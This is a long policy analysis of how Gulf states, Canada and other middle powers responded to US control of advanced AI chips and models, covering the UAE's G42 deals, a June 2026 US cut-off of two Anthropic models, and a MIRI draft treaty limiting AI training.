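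### A successor to oil

Gulf governments increasingly see AI as central to their economies after oil, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. Data centres let them turn cheap energy into a service they can sell abroad. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reports that in October 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible Emirati export. The Gulf states also want strategic influence. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) quotes a Saudi-based executive who hoped the region would become the "third epicenter" of AI, after the United States and China. It also mentions speculation that Gulf rulers hoped to give Washington a reason to keep defending them once their oil mattered less.

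In return, the two Gulf states offer money, energy and land. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Just Security estimates that before the 2026 war with Iran, it took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE, compared with two years in the United States. But neither Gulf state makes advanced chips, and in late 2023 the Biden administration effectively barred both from buying Nvidia's best ones. *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European foreign-policy think tank ECFR, explains that both had close ties to Chinese technology firms and that American officials feared the chips would end up in China.

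### The agreements, from Microsoft to Stargate

In December 2023 Xiao said that G42 would drop its Chinese partners, partly because of the American lead in technology (Fortune, 2023). In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The deal rested on an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

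Donald Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, just after his administration withdrew the Biden-era plan to ration chips by country. The United States and the UAE then announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Al Otaiba (2025) gave a target of 200 megawatts for 2026 in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*. The campus includes Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to G42 (2025).

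Fortune (2025) reported a draft deal that would let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies building data centres in the UAE would get the rest. On the same trip, Nvidia agreed to sell an initial 18,000 chips to Humain, Saudi Arabia's new state AI company. Humain later spoke of 600,000 over three years.

The licences covered far fewer chips than the UAE's planned campus would need. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Just Security says this would fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. At that rate, the 200 megawatts planned for the UAE campus in 2026 would need about 70,000 chips, and the whole campus about 1.75 million. Humain received some chips in December. The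 Emirati ambassador confirmed a first delivery to the UAE in May 2026 but gave no number.

By then Iranian drones and missiles had hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards had threatened the Stargate campus in a video. Just Security calculates that even a six-month delay, slightly higher building costs and war insurance would probably make a data centre less profitable in the UAE than in the United States.

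In July the American government made a much larger concession, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies can now receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department decides otherwise. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again. The official reasons for the concession included Emirati help in the war. Freifeld (2026) points out in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment.

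Stargate UAE was still not running in late October 2026, when EconoTimes reported that the first 200 megawatts were due before the end of the year. The embassy puts the campus at 500 megawatts in 2026, perhaps because it counts more than Stargate. An Nvidia executive said in October that the company's regional plans had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). A month later, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) warned that trouble at Nvidia could complicate those plans.

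Qatar seems to be taking a similar approach. iFynx's *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a software company's blog post, says Qatar may import up to 300,000 chips through 2028, a third of them for its own AI company, on terms that Washington has not published.

### Who checks whom

As a first safeguard, G42 removed its Huawei hardware and moved work to Microsoft's cloud, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, told Congress in February 2026 that to the best of his knowledge G42 had cut its Chinese ties. But G42's stakes in Chinese companies reportedly passed to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, G42's chairman and the UAE's national security adviser. It is much harder for an auditor to establish whether a data centre's owners still have interests in China than to check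 its server rooms for Huawei parts.

The July rule also limits who may use the chips, because it exempts a shipment from licensing only if every end user is on the approved list. The approval for government agencies does not extend to state-owned companies or contractors. Steptoe, a law firm, says that separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply. But Just Security warns that the earlier limits on remote access from China were conditions of the export licences, so they ended once G42 no longer needed a licence. A Chinese company might rent computing time on chips that it could not legally buy. It is unclear how far the list of approved users would prevent this.

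The November 2025 licences also required reporting. The Commerce Department called the conditions "rigorous", and its export bureau was still discussing them with the companies when it granted the licences, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. The bureau said it would monitor compliance. Humain presumably still has to meet these conditions, because the July rule did not cover Saudi Arabia.

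G42 handles physical security under what it calls its Regulated Technology Environment, which it says includes controls on entry and computer access, staff screening, constant logging and the separation of regulated equipment from the rest. Al Otaiba promised regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments. Microsoft, an American company, also gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology.

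The most ambitious safeguard is a system for tracking the chips, which G42 announced its "intent to develop" in February 2026. It would confirm where each chip was, who controlled it and whether its use was authorised, and would use cryptography to track the chips' work at the level of individual tokens. Helberg described it as a voluntary pilot that could give American policymakers "total transparency" (Combs 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). The embassy writes as if the tracking already works, but G42's announcement describes most of it as a plan. The United States also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to stop smuggling, according to the July rule. The rule does not mention surprise visits to data centres.

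American officials and companies receive all this evidence, and the Emirati government receives some of it. G42 has computing sites in California, Minnesota, Texas and New York, and Xiao has promised to match in the United States whatever G42 builds at home, "maintaining symmetry and trust at every layer". He was talking about investment, and no published agreement lets Emirati officials monitor American data centres.

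A third country would find it hard to judge how well the checks work, because neither government appears to have published the full text of the assurance agreement, the conditions of the November licences, any audit results or the number of chips delivered.

### Access, and some hedging

The desire for access to American chips explains most of this record. The UAE offered itself for inspection, as a government seeking chips would, and received them in return. The July rule removed G42's need for a licence, which might have shown whether the UAE also valued the monitoring for its own sake. Its embassy still advertises the tracking pilot. But G42's approval expires in April, so the UAE has good reason to keep American officials happy whether or not it values the monitoring.

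MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI fund, has backed OpenAI and the American Stargate project. In the earlier model, such investments may hedge against dominance by reducing *D*, the loss from someone else's decisive lead, because a part-owner of the likely winner shares the profits and may get better treatment. But the money also helps the leader move faster, which could raise *p*, the chance of a decisive lead. A government that greatly feared American domination would probably hesitate to fund it. A minority shareholder also gets no general right to see what a company is training.

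The Gulf states' dealings with Chinese firms are easier to explain by a fear of losing supply than by a fear that the United States or China will gain a decisive lead. ECFR reports that after the 2023 restrictions, Chinese companies offered the Gulf states AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. Saudi state funds have continued to invest in Chinese AI, and Huawei runs cloud data centres in the kingdom. These ties give Saudi Arabia another supplier if the United States cuts it off, but they would do little to protect it if either superpower gained overwhelming power.

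According to Just Security, two Gulf investments in France suggest an interest in keeping options outside the dominant American and Chinese systems. MGX has put more money into a Paris data centre project anchored by Mistral, and the Saudi oil company Aramco has invested in Pasqal, a French quantum computing firm. ECFR wants Europe and the Gulf to go further and resist American and Chinese pressure together. Al Otaiba, however, says of American technology, "We are not hedging." G42's search for other chip suppliers partly supports him, because the alternatives to Nvidia that it considered, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, are all American (Semafor, *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*, 2025). Buying from several American suppliers would protect G42 against trouble at one company but not against a decision in Washington.

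There is less evidence for a safety motive. G42 has its own safety framework for frontier AI and has signed voluntary commitments alongside other developers. But the American checks mainly concern theft, smuggling and unauthorised use, so an approved company could train a dangerous model in Abu Dhabi without breaking the published rules.

A desire for international standing probably plays some part. G42 offers its tracking system as a blueprint for members of the American-led Pax Silica group, and the embassy calls the partnership a "gold standard". This is an unusual way to seek influence, because the UAE would gain it by setting an example of how to be inspected. The hope of military protection also falls outside the four motives. Any Gulf rulers who expected American data centres to keep them safe have been disappointed, because Iran attacked the data centres in the war.

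### A valued partner or a dependent one

Chatham House says the UAE aligned with the United States from a position of strength, giving up hopes of full technological independence but using its capital, energy and location to win investment and privileged access to American AI. It calls the country "a valued partner, not a vassal state". The July rule is strong evidence for this view. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments in it and no visible concessions over China or Russia, and thinks that, on paper, the UAE got everything it had asked for.

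TNW argues that each of G42's concessions, including removing Huawei equipment and accepting monitoring, gained it only temporary permission. Bloomberg has since reported that G42 executives held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, which would secure G42's supply of chips after April 2027. G42 declined to comment. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake already own shares in G42, so Washington now seems to want American control of the company as well as American investment.

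The dates support TNW, since G42's approval lasts just under nine months, while a 100-megawatt data centre took 22 months to connect even before the war. If G42 had started one on the day the rule took effect, its permission to buy chips would have expired long before the building was ready. But the approvals for Emirati government agencies and the eight American companies have no expiry date, so the campus could carry on without G42 and the government could still buy chips for its own agencies. The UAE might, however, be left without an Emirati company that controls a large share of the computing.

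Political ties in Washington may also have helped. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of a cryptocurrency venture founded by the Trump and Witkoff families, months before the November licences. Helberg rejected any connection, and TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. Just Security expected scrutiny of the chip deals to grow if control of Congress changed, and the Democrats won both houses in November 2026. If access did depend partly on personal relationships, it may end when those relationships do.

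The UAE seems to have used its strength to get good terms, while remaining dependent on the United States. It has no guarantee that those terms will last, and Chatham House warns that an aligned state has little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change.

### Reusing the safeguards in a treaty

An international agreement would need some of the same tools: a register of chips, proof of their location, access logs and outside auditors. G42's system could be a useful trial, since inspectors will need experience of monitoring a large working data centre. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that Washington formalise the oversight in its Gulf deals and combine the deals into a wider international framework.

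The export checks ask a different question from a treaty, though. Suppose an agreement banned training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and an approved American company used 35,000 chips in Abu Dhabi for 30 days. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, the total would be

35,000 × 10^15 × 2.6 × 10^6 s ≈ 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The export check would find nothing wrong, because the chips would be in the right place and the user would be on the approved list. But if the company had spent the month on one training run, it would have exceeded the treaty limit nine times over. To detect this, inspectors would need to know that the chips were training a model rather than answering customers' questions, and that all the work belonged to a single run. G42's workload records might help if they were detailed enough, but nobody has shown publicly that they are.

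The evidence would also have to reach someone other than the United States, because China would have little reason to trust a system that an American partner built to American specifications, with American chips, partly to keep those chips away from China. An international inspectorate could receive the same data, as one does for the UAE's nuclear plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Trump administration would probably resist this, since it opposes working with international governing bodies on AI frameworks, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Its July rule also showed that checks that depend on export licences are fragile, because the supplier can drop them to reward an ally.

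The UAE itself might object less to international inspectors. It has already agreed to let foreigners monitor G42's chips, so admitting a second set of inspectors would be a small further concession. The American companies would have more to lose. If the reported plan holds, they will own about four-fifths of the imported chips, and Stargate UAE will serve OpenAI, so inspectors in Abu Dhabi would be examining some of the computing behind America's frontier AI.

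This gives the Gulf states some bargaining power that they have not used. As the host, the UAE can measure how much electricity the campus draws and could count the equipment that comes through its ports. It could also require fuller records of large training runs in exchange for land and power, and share those records with other governments. Outsiders could then check only the part of the American program that had moved to the Gulf. The requirement might also persuade the companies to build elsewhere, which may be why no Gulf government has proposed it.

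## Canada and its partners after the June 2026 cut-off of American models

The Gulf states had to bargain for American chips, but most American allies expected to buy access to American models as ordinary customers. On 12 June 2026 the United States barred foreigners from using two of the most capable models, with immediate effect, but relented within three weeks. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had been urging middle powers since January to depend less on Washington, and the cut-off gave them a specific reason to do so.

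### From 2 June to 1 July

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, so they could repair their own code. On 2 June it announced access for about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The Financial Times named 14 of the countries, including Canada, Japan, Germany and India, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

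A week later Anthropic released two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

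The US government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then tested older and weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws. Anthropic thought Amazon's finding was too minor to justify a recall. Fortune (2026) reported that a Commerce Department spokesman described a broader aim of keeping America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security".

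On 26 June the department let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6, its newest model, but only to a few partners whose names it had shared with the government. Bloomberg put the number at 20, according to The Stack. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it limited the release at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default. Winter-Levy writes in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) that the government barred a public release. On either account, the limits on GPT-5.6 also kept out most Americans, so they are weaker evidence than the June directive is that Washington will favour its own citizens.

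The department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, after the company agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, MeriTalk reports. Access to Fable 5 returned the next day. On 30 June Anthropic was still discussing with officials when its foreign cybersecurity partners could use Mythos 5.

### What the episode changed

The directive covered only two models, both three days old, so it was narrower than some later accounts suggest. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so the foreign organisations that had just gained access to Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it. Allies had more reason to worry about the precedent than about the three weeks of lost access, because the United States had shown it could withdraw a commercial model from every other country in an afternoon.

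The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also took the models away from American businesses because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. That gave the government a reason to settle quickly. Foreign users may lose this protection if AI companies start checking every customer's nationality, perhaps to avoid another shutdown. The United States could then cut off foreigners without disrupting its own companies.

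The settlement increased outside testing of Anthropic's models, but it mainly benefited the American government. Anthropic promised to give that government expanded early access to new models, staff to work with its evaluators, and a share of the company's computing power for testing. Allied governments got no comparable promise. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but this gave Britain no say in whether its citizens could use the model.

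### Carney's "third path"

Canada was already seeking partners before the cut-off. At Davos in January 2026, Carney (2026) said Canadians could no longer assume that geography and alliances would automatically bring them prosperity and security, and he wanted middle powers to do something more ambitious than build higher walls. In February, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI and launched an alliance for cooperation on advanced technologies (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Five days later, Canadian and Norwegian ministers met and agreed to explore joint work on frontier models (Government of Canada, *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, 2026).

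Carney spoke in Dublin on 13 June, the day after the directive. He said that middle powers could choose "to compete for favour or to combine to create a third path with impact", as quoted in Newswav's *Ahead of G7 Summit, Canadian PM Carney urges middle powers*. He had taken much the same position in January, and his argument was about size in general, so the remark may not have been a reply to Washington's order. Canada and the EU together, he said, have more than twice the population of the United States and an economy of comparable scale. Gillies (2026), in *Canada's Carney says middle-power countries shouldn't compete for favor with the U.S*, presents the trip as part of a longer turn away from the United States and towards Europe.

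Carney has combined closer ties with other middle powers and a selective economic rapprochement with China, according to Philipp Lausberg, an analyst in Brussels whose comments the Carnegie Endowment published in September. Lausberg admires this approach but doubts that the EU could simply copy it. Canada has not quite distanced itself from both superpowers, as a government that feared them equally would try to do. China gives Canada another trading partner if the United States becomes unreliable, which reduces Canada's dependence. But closer ties with China would be an odd priority for a government that mainly feared one of the two gaining a decisive lead in AI.

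### What Canada and the EU agreed in Montréal

Carney hosted the EU's leaders in Montréal on 30 October 2026, where they launched an Alliance for the Future, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026). The European Council's *Joint Statement* (2026) describes the Alliance as "a common prosperity and economic security space". The leaders promised to work together on the technologies that AI depends on, including data, models, software, and "trusted and sovereign" cloud and computing facilities. They also promised to coordinate more closely on AI in the G7 and G20. They criticised Washington by name, saying they deeply regretted American sanctions on the International Criminal Court.

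The most concrete result for AI was access to computing power. Canada will join the EU's supercomputer program (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). Canadian researchers and start-ups will be able to use Jupiter, a machine in Germany, and the other supercomputers that the EU helps fund. But the partners' combined facilities still do not match the huge data centres in the United States (Loupia, 2026, *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*). Canada is also negotiating a form of associate status with the EU, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Carney pursuing ‘associate’ EU membership* (2026).

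The Middle Power Charter that some Canadians discussed before the summit was a proposal from commentators, separate from the official commitments. A group of foreign-policy experts urged Canada and the EU to outline a charter in Montréal that would commit democracies to defend their independence and cooperate on essential technologies. The Canadian writer Don Tapscott wanted it to go further. In *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026), he argues that technological sovereignty and global AI governance should be central to it. He compares it to the Atlantic Charter of 1941, though Roosevelt and Churchill wrote that one themselves. The official commitments were to shared infrastructure and closer coordination. None of the AI measures described here would let Canadian or European officials find out what an American company was training.

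### Four futures for a middle power

A country's best response to the cut-off depends on how AI develops. In an article that the Carnegie Endowment published two days before the Montréal summit, Winter-Levy sorts the possibilities by the speed of frontier progress and the size of the "frontier premium". This premium is the gap between the leading models and ones that anyone can get cheaply.

The harm from losing access to the best models depends on both how far behind the alternatives are and how fast the best models improve. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Suppose a country loses access and has to rely on models that are nine months behind, the midpoint of that range. If the best models double in some useful ability every year, the country's models are worse by a factor of 2^(9/12), or about 1.7. If the ability doubles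 every three months, the factor is 2^(9/3), or 8. The delay is a nuisance in the first case, but in the second it could leave the country's networks almost undefended.

The table below shows the four combinations. The first row follows Winter-Levy's account. The placement of the other three names and the strategies beside them are inferred from the two variables.

| Scenario | Progress | Gap | A suitable strategy |
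|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Control something the frontier developers need, and trade it for continued access |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate a place among the favoured customers, and use the time to build capacity with allies |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Adopt cheap models quickly, and help companies and workers adjust |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Use cheap models better than competitors do |

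In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that nobody else can easily copy, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. American security agencies press for tighter limits as the models gain military uses. Winter-Levy sees the June directive as an early sign of this world, but the incident also offers evidence against it. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same flaws as Fable, so the gap on that task was close to zero. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted the controls lifted.

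A decisive lead is most likely in Chokepoint World, so a government that expects this scenario has the strongest reason to want American programs verified. The United States would also have the most to lose by admitting inspectors in that scenario. In the two scenarios with a small gap, dozens of developers might have models almost as good as the best. A treaty covering only the two superpowers would leave much of that danger unaddressed, and fear of domination would be a poor reason to sign it.

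Governments do not know which future they will get, so Winter-Levy recommends supply-chain leverage, which has some value in almost every future and the most value in those where AI threatens middle powers most. One precedent is Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s. The article's survey of strategies includes building sovereign models, pooling resources with allies, finding chokepoints and adopting AI faster, but not inspecting foreign programs.

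### Bottlenecks, or a frontier developer of their own

Anton Leicht made a fuller case for this kind of leverage in an early 2025 essay. He argued that as AI makes intelligence cheaper, other things become scarcer, such as chipmaking equipment, industrial data, robots and factories. He advised middle powers to become indispensable in one of these areas and negotiate access to frontier models in return. The Netherlands and Taiwan have the supply chain for chips, Japan and South Korea are strong in robotics, and Germany has a large manufacturing industry. He wanted them to negotiate early because he expected the terms to get worse as AI became more powerful.

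Part of his argument is that AI multiplies whatever a country already has. Suppose national strength equals industrial capacity times the factor by which AI improves it. In an invented example, the United States has 10 units of capacity, China has 18, and some American allies have 6 between them. Alone, the United States needs AI that is 1.8 times as useful as China's to match China's strength. With its allies it has 16 units, and needs AI only 18/16, or about 1.13, times as useful. The allies' factories are then very valuable to Washington, and the allies can ask for models in exchange.

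This reasoning assumes that no lead in AI is decisive. If superintelligence allowed its owner to disarm everyone else, the owner would have little need for German factories. Leicht considered that outcome and thought it might well be infeasible. In the earlier model, he was assuming a low *p* (the chance of a decisive lead). A government that shares this assumption gains little from verified limits unless it also fears catastrophe.

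Leicht also warned middle powers against building frontier models, because he thought they lacked the energy, chips, talent and capital. He has since changed his advice. In an interview that Reed published, he argued that allied democracies should compete by building their own models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. He now worries that countries without frontier AI will fall steadily further behind those that own it, until they cannot refuse a dominant power that wants their land or a military base. He states this fear of domination much more openly than governments do in most official documents.

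The project would cost $125 billion a year. For a group of countries with a combined annual output of $25 trillion, that is about half a percent, which seems affordable. But five American companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, so the coalition would be trying to catch up while spending less than a fifth as much each year. The project would also need American chips at first, and the United States could refuse to sell them. The coalition would then have to threaten the supply of something like ASML's chipmaking machines, so even this plan relies on the coalition controlling a bottleneck.

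An allied developer might make middle powers less vulnerable to coercion without making AI safer. It would add a competitor to the race, and the alliance's members might become less willing to accept limits after spending $500 billion. But an alliance with a serious program would have something to offer in a treaty, and the superpowers would have a reason to want that program inspected.

Forethought, a research group, suggests a cheaper approach. Middle powers could host secure data centres for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access to their best models, buy shares in those companies, and use the models so widely that a cut-off would hurt the companies. The UAE has already done much of this. The June cut-off showed the plan's weakness, which is that an AI company cannot keep its promise of access if its government forbids it.

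### Joining the American group

While commentators discussed coalitions of middle powers, many governments were joining one led by the United States. Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply chain for chips and AI, had seven signatories when it began in December 2025. By its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, it had 24, according to Verfassungsblog (2026), a German site on constitutional law. The new signatories included the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. The controls on Fable 5 were still in force when the summit opened.

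The EU had begun this process before the cut-off. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reported that member states' representatives were due to approve it on 3 June, after France and others had asked for more say over how the EU would act in the group. So the directive neither prompted the signature nor prevented it. Verfassungsblog complains that the European Parliament held no debate beforehand and that nobody published an assessment of the consequences.

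The European Commission said that joining Pax Silica would contribute to Europe's technological sovereignty (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, instead promotes "innovation sovereignty" and thinks the "digital sovereignty" favoured at the United Nations could lead to "synchronized mediocrity", according to Start Magazine. The declaration evidently accommodates both Europe's wish to rely less on American technology and Helberg's wish for partners to build on it.

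The Dutch signature matters most for Leicht's strategy, because ASML gives the Netherlands perhaps the strongest bottleneck of any middle power. Membership may help the Dutch government use that bottleneck to secure guaranteed access. It could also make the bottleneck harder to use against Washington, if members come to expect equipment to flow freely among them. Joining had evidently not settled whether members would have access, since many were still seeking reassurance in July.

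Japan also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, available from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and was on the Financial Times list of countries whose organisations gained access to Mythos Preview. In the statement, the signatories call for trusted collaboration on minerals, energy, computing and chips. This language fits a supply-chain partner, but it is little evidence of how Japanese officials privately viewed the cut-off. Start Magazine does not list Canada among the main signatories, which fits Carney's reluctance to compete for American favour.

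### Why a cut-off leads to demands for access

In the earlier model, an ally that expected the United States to treat it well thought a decisive lead quite likely (*p* = 0.2, *D* = 10), but still rejected limits on AI because they removed only 1 unit of risk and reduced its benefits by 3. After the cut-off, the ally may trust the likely winner less, which raises *D*. It may also expect to get less out of AI, because it could lose the best models again, which lowers *B*. If *D* rises to 20 and *B* falls from 10 to 6, limits remove 2 units of risk in exchange for 1.8 units of lost benefits, so the ally prefers them.

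If the ally instead obtains a reliable guarantee of access, *B* returns to 10, its loss from limits returns to 3, and it rejects limits again even though its trust has not recovered. A government in this position could respond to the same shock by supporting a treaty or by bargaining for access. Bargaining is usually quicker because it does not require China's agreement.

Most of the official response fits the second course. Canada sought computing power and partners, the EU continued to invest in its own capacity while joining the American group, and several governments had begun working on sovereign technology before June. These choices reflect both the access motive and a real worry about dependence. The public record cannot rule out a confidential request to verify American programs, but an interest in verification does not explain what these governments did.

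Verification also could not have restored the allies' access to Fable, because it supplies information and they had not lost access for lack of it. They knew that the model existed, and British experts had tested its safeguards. An inspector in Anthropic's offices on 12 June could have confirmed that the company was obeying the directive, but could not have lifted it. Inspection would address a different danger, that an American program nobody abroad can observe is becoming powerful enough to threaten allies more seriously than a loss of access would.

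Some private funders want middle powers to prepare for a role in verification. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million for work on how these countries can help make AI safe, and lists them as possible independent evaluators and "neutral parties for agreement verification". Middle powers could in principle offer chipmaking equipment, land and electricity in exchange for inspection rights as well as access to models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help these countries coordinate, which would make a demand for inspections more credible. But a government that has just lost its best defence against cyberattacks will probably ask for the model back before it asks for inspection rights.

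## What an agreement led by the United States and China would leave to other states

If the United States and China agreed to limit their AI programs, other governments would have to accept inspection rules that the two had written mainly for each other. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, drafted a full set of such rules in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they think nobody yet knows how to control it and it could lead to human extinction. Their draft sets the same limits for every member but lets the United States and China make most of the decisions.

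### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. People could keep using existing models but could not train one further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times the level of the proposed ban. If India trained one model on all 38,000 chips of its AI mission, at the generous speed assumed earlier, it would reach the limit in about 19 hours. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody can predict how much computation makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms let later models do more with the same amount.

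To enforce the limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Three eight-chip servers in one building exceed that threshold, so the rule would apply to some university departments. Members would have 120 days to find and register their chips, would update the register at least every 90 days, and would give two weeks' notice before moving any. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so a cheat who stayed below the threshold would make slow progress.

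Better algorithms could make these limits ineffective. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do what 432 could do at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general AI models more capable or make verification less reliable. By the draft's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so members could monitor it through interviews, whistleblower programs and ordinary intelligence work. For a country with many such researchers but few chips, this restriction might matter more than the limit on training.

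At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to large data centres, because today's chips lack the security features needed for reliable remote monitoring. Scher and colleagues expect those features to take another two to five years to develop.

### What other members could see and decide

The United States and China are the only initial members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and they fund the budget. A technical body keeps the registers and coordinates inspections, but the council appoints its director and either superpower can veto its decisions.

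| Matter | United States and China | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the limits | Each has a veto | Can join the debate if the council invites them |
| Runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors from both must approve | Need permission from the same two inspectors |
| Information on declared runs | Receive it from the technical body | Receive sensitive details if the council invites them to its sessions |
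| Challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a suspicious site) | Approve them | May carry them out once approved |

A Canadian company that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would first have to let the technical body review all its training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, would then have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. The inspectors would not be allowed to take any data away, but the company would still have to show its methods to officials from the two countries where its main competitors are based. American and Chinese companies would need the same two approvals, but no Canadian inspector would have a say in their runs.

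Other members would help monitor the registration of chips, including by visiting sites. Challenge inspections, which a worried government would most want, are the weak point because the council must approve each one by consensus. As that article stands, the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The draft takes challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members of that treaty's council vote to stop it.

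The draft agreement would give a government that fears domination only part of what it should want. It does limit both superpowers, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let its nuclear members keep their weapons. But it depends on the two continuing to want to catch each other cheating. If both decided to resume large training runs, they could agree to raise the limit. The new limit would apply to everyone, but the two superpowers would gain most because they hold about 90% of the known computing power.

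Members would keep their existing AI applications and their chips. The technical body could exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even from the ban on large training runs. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure to encourage them to join, but do not say how much of either.

A state that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and possibly sanctions and visa bans. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could escalate to other means of disrupting its work. India was able to build a bomb after refusing to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the draft agreement is meant to prevent any country from doing the same with superintelligence.

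### Why the council has two seats

The draft gives the United States and China control because no agreement could work without them. Each would insist on checking the other itself, and the draft lets both continue their own intelligence work alongside the joint inspections. Scher and colleagues add that a small council can change the rules faster. If fifty governments each had a veto, a limit that a new algorithm had made obsolete might stay in force for years. Under the draft, the director of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

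The draft compares the council to the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear inspections. The comparison is weak because that board has 35 members. The American-Soviet missile treaties, which the draft also cites, are a closer precedent. Each superpower inspected the other under those treaties, while the agency separately inspected other states. The draft combines these two kinds of inspection and puts the United States and China in charge of both.

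The council could expand later to include states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development". South Korea would have a good case for joining, as would the Netherlands because of ASML's chipmaking machines. Canada and Brazil would have a weaker case.

### A data centre that both superpowers trust

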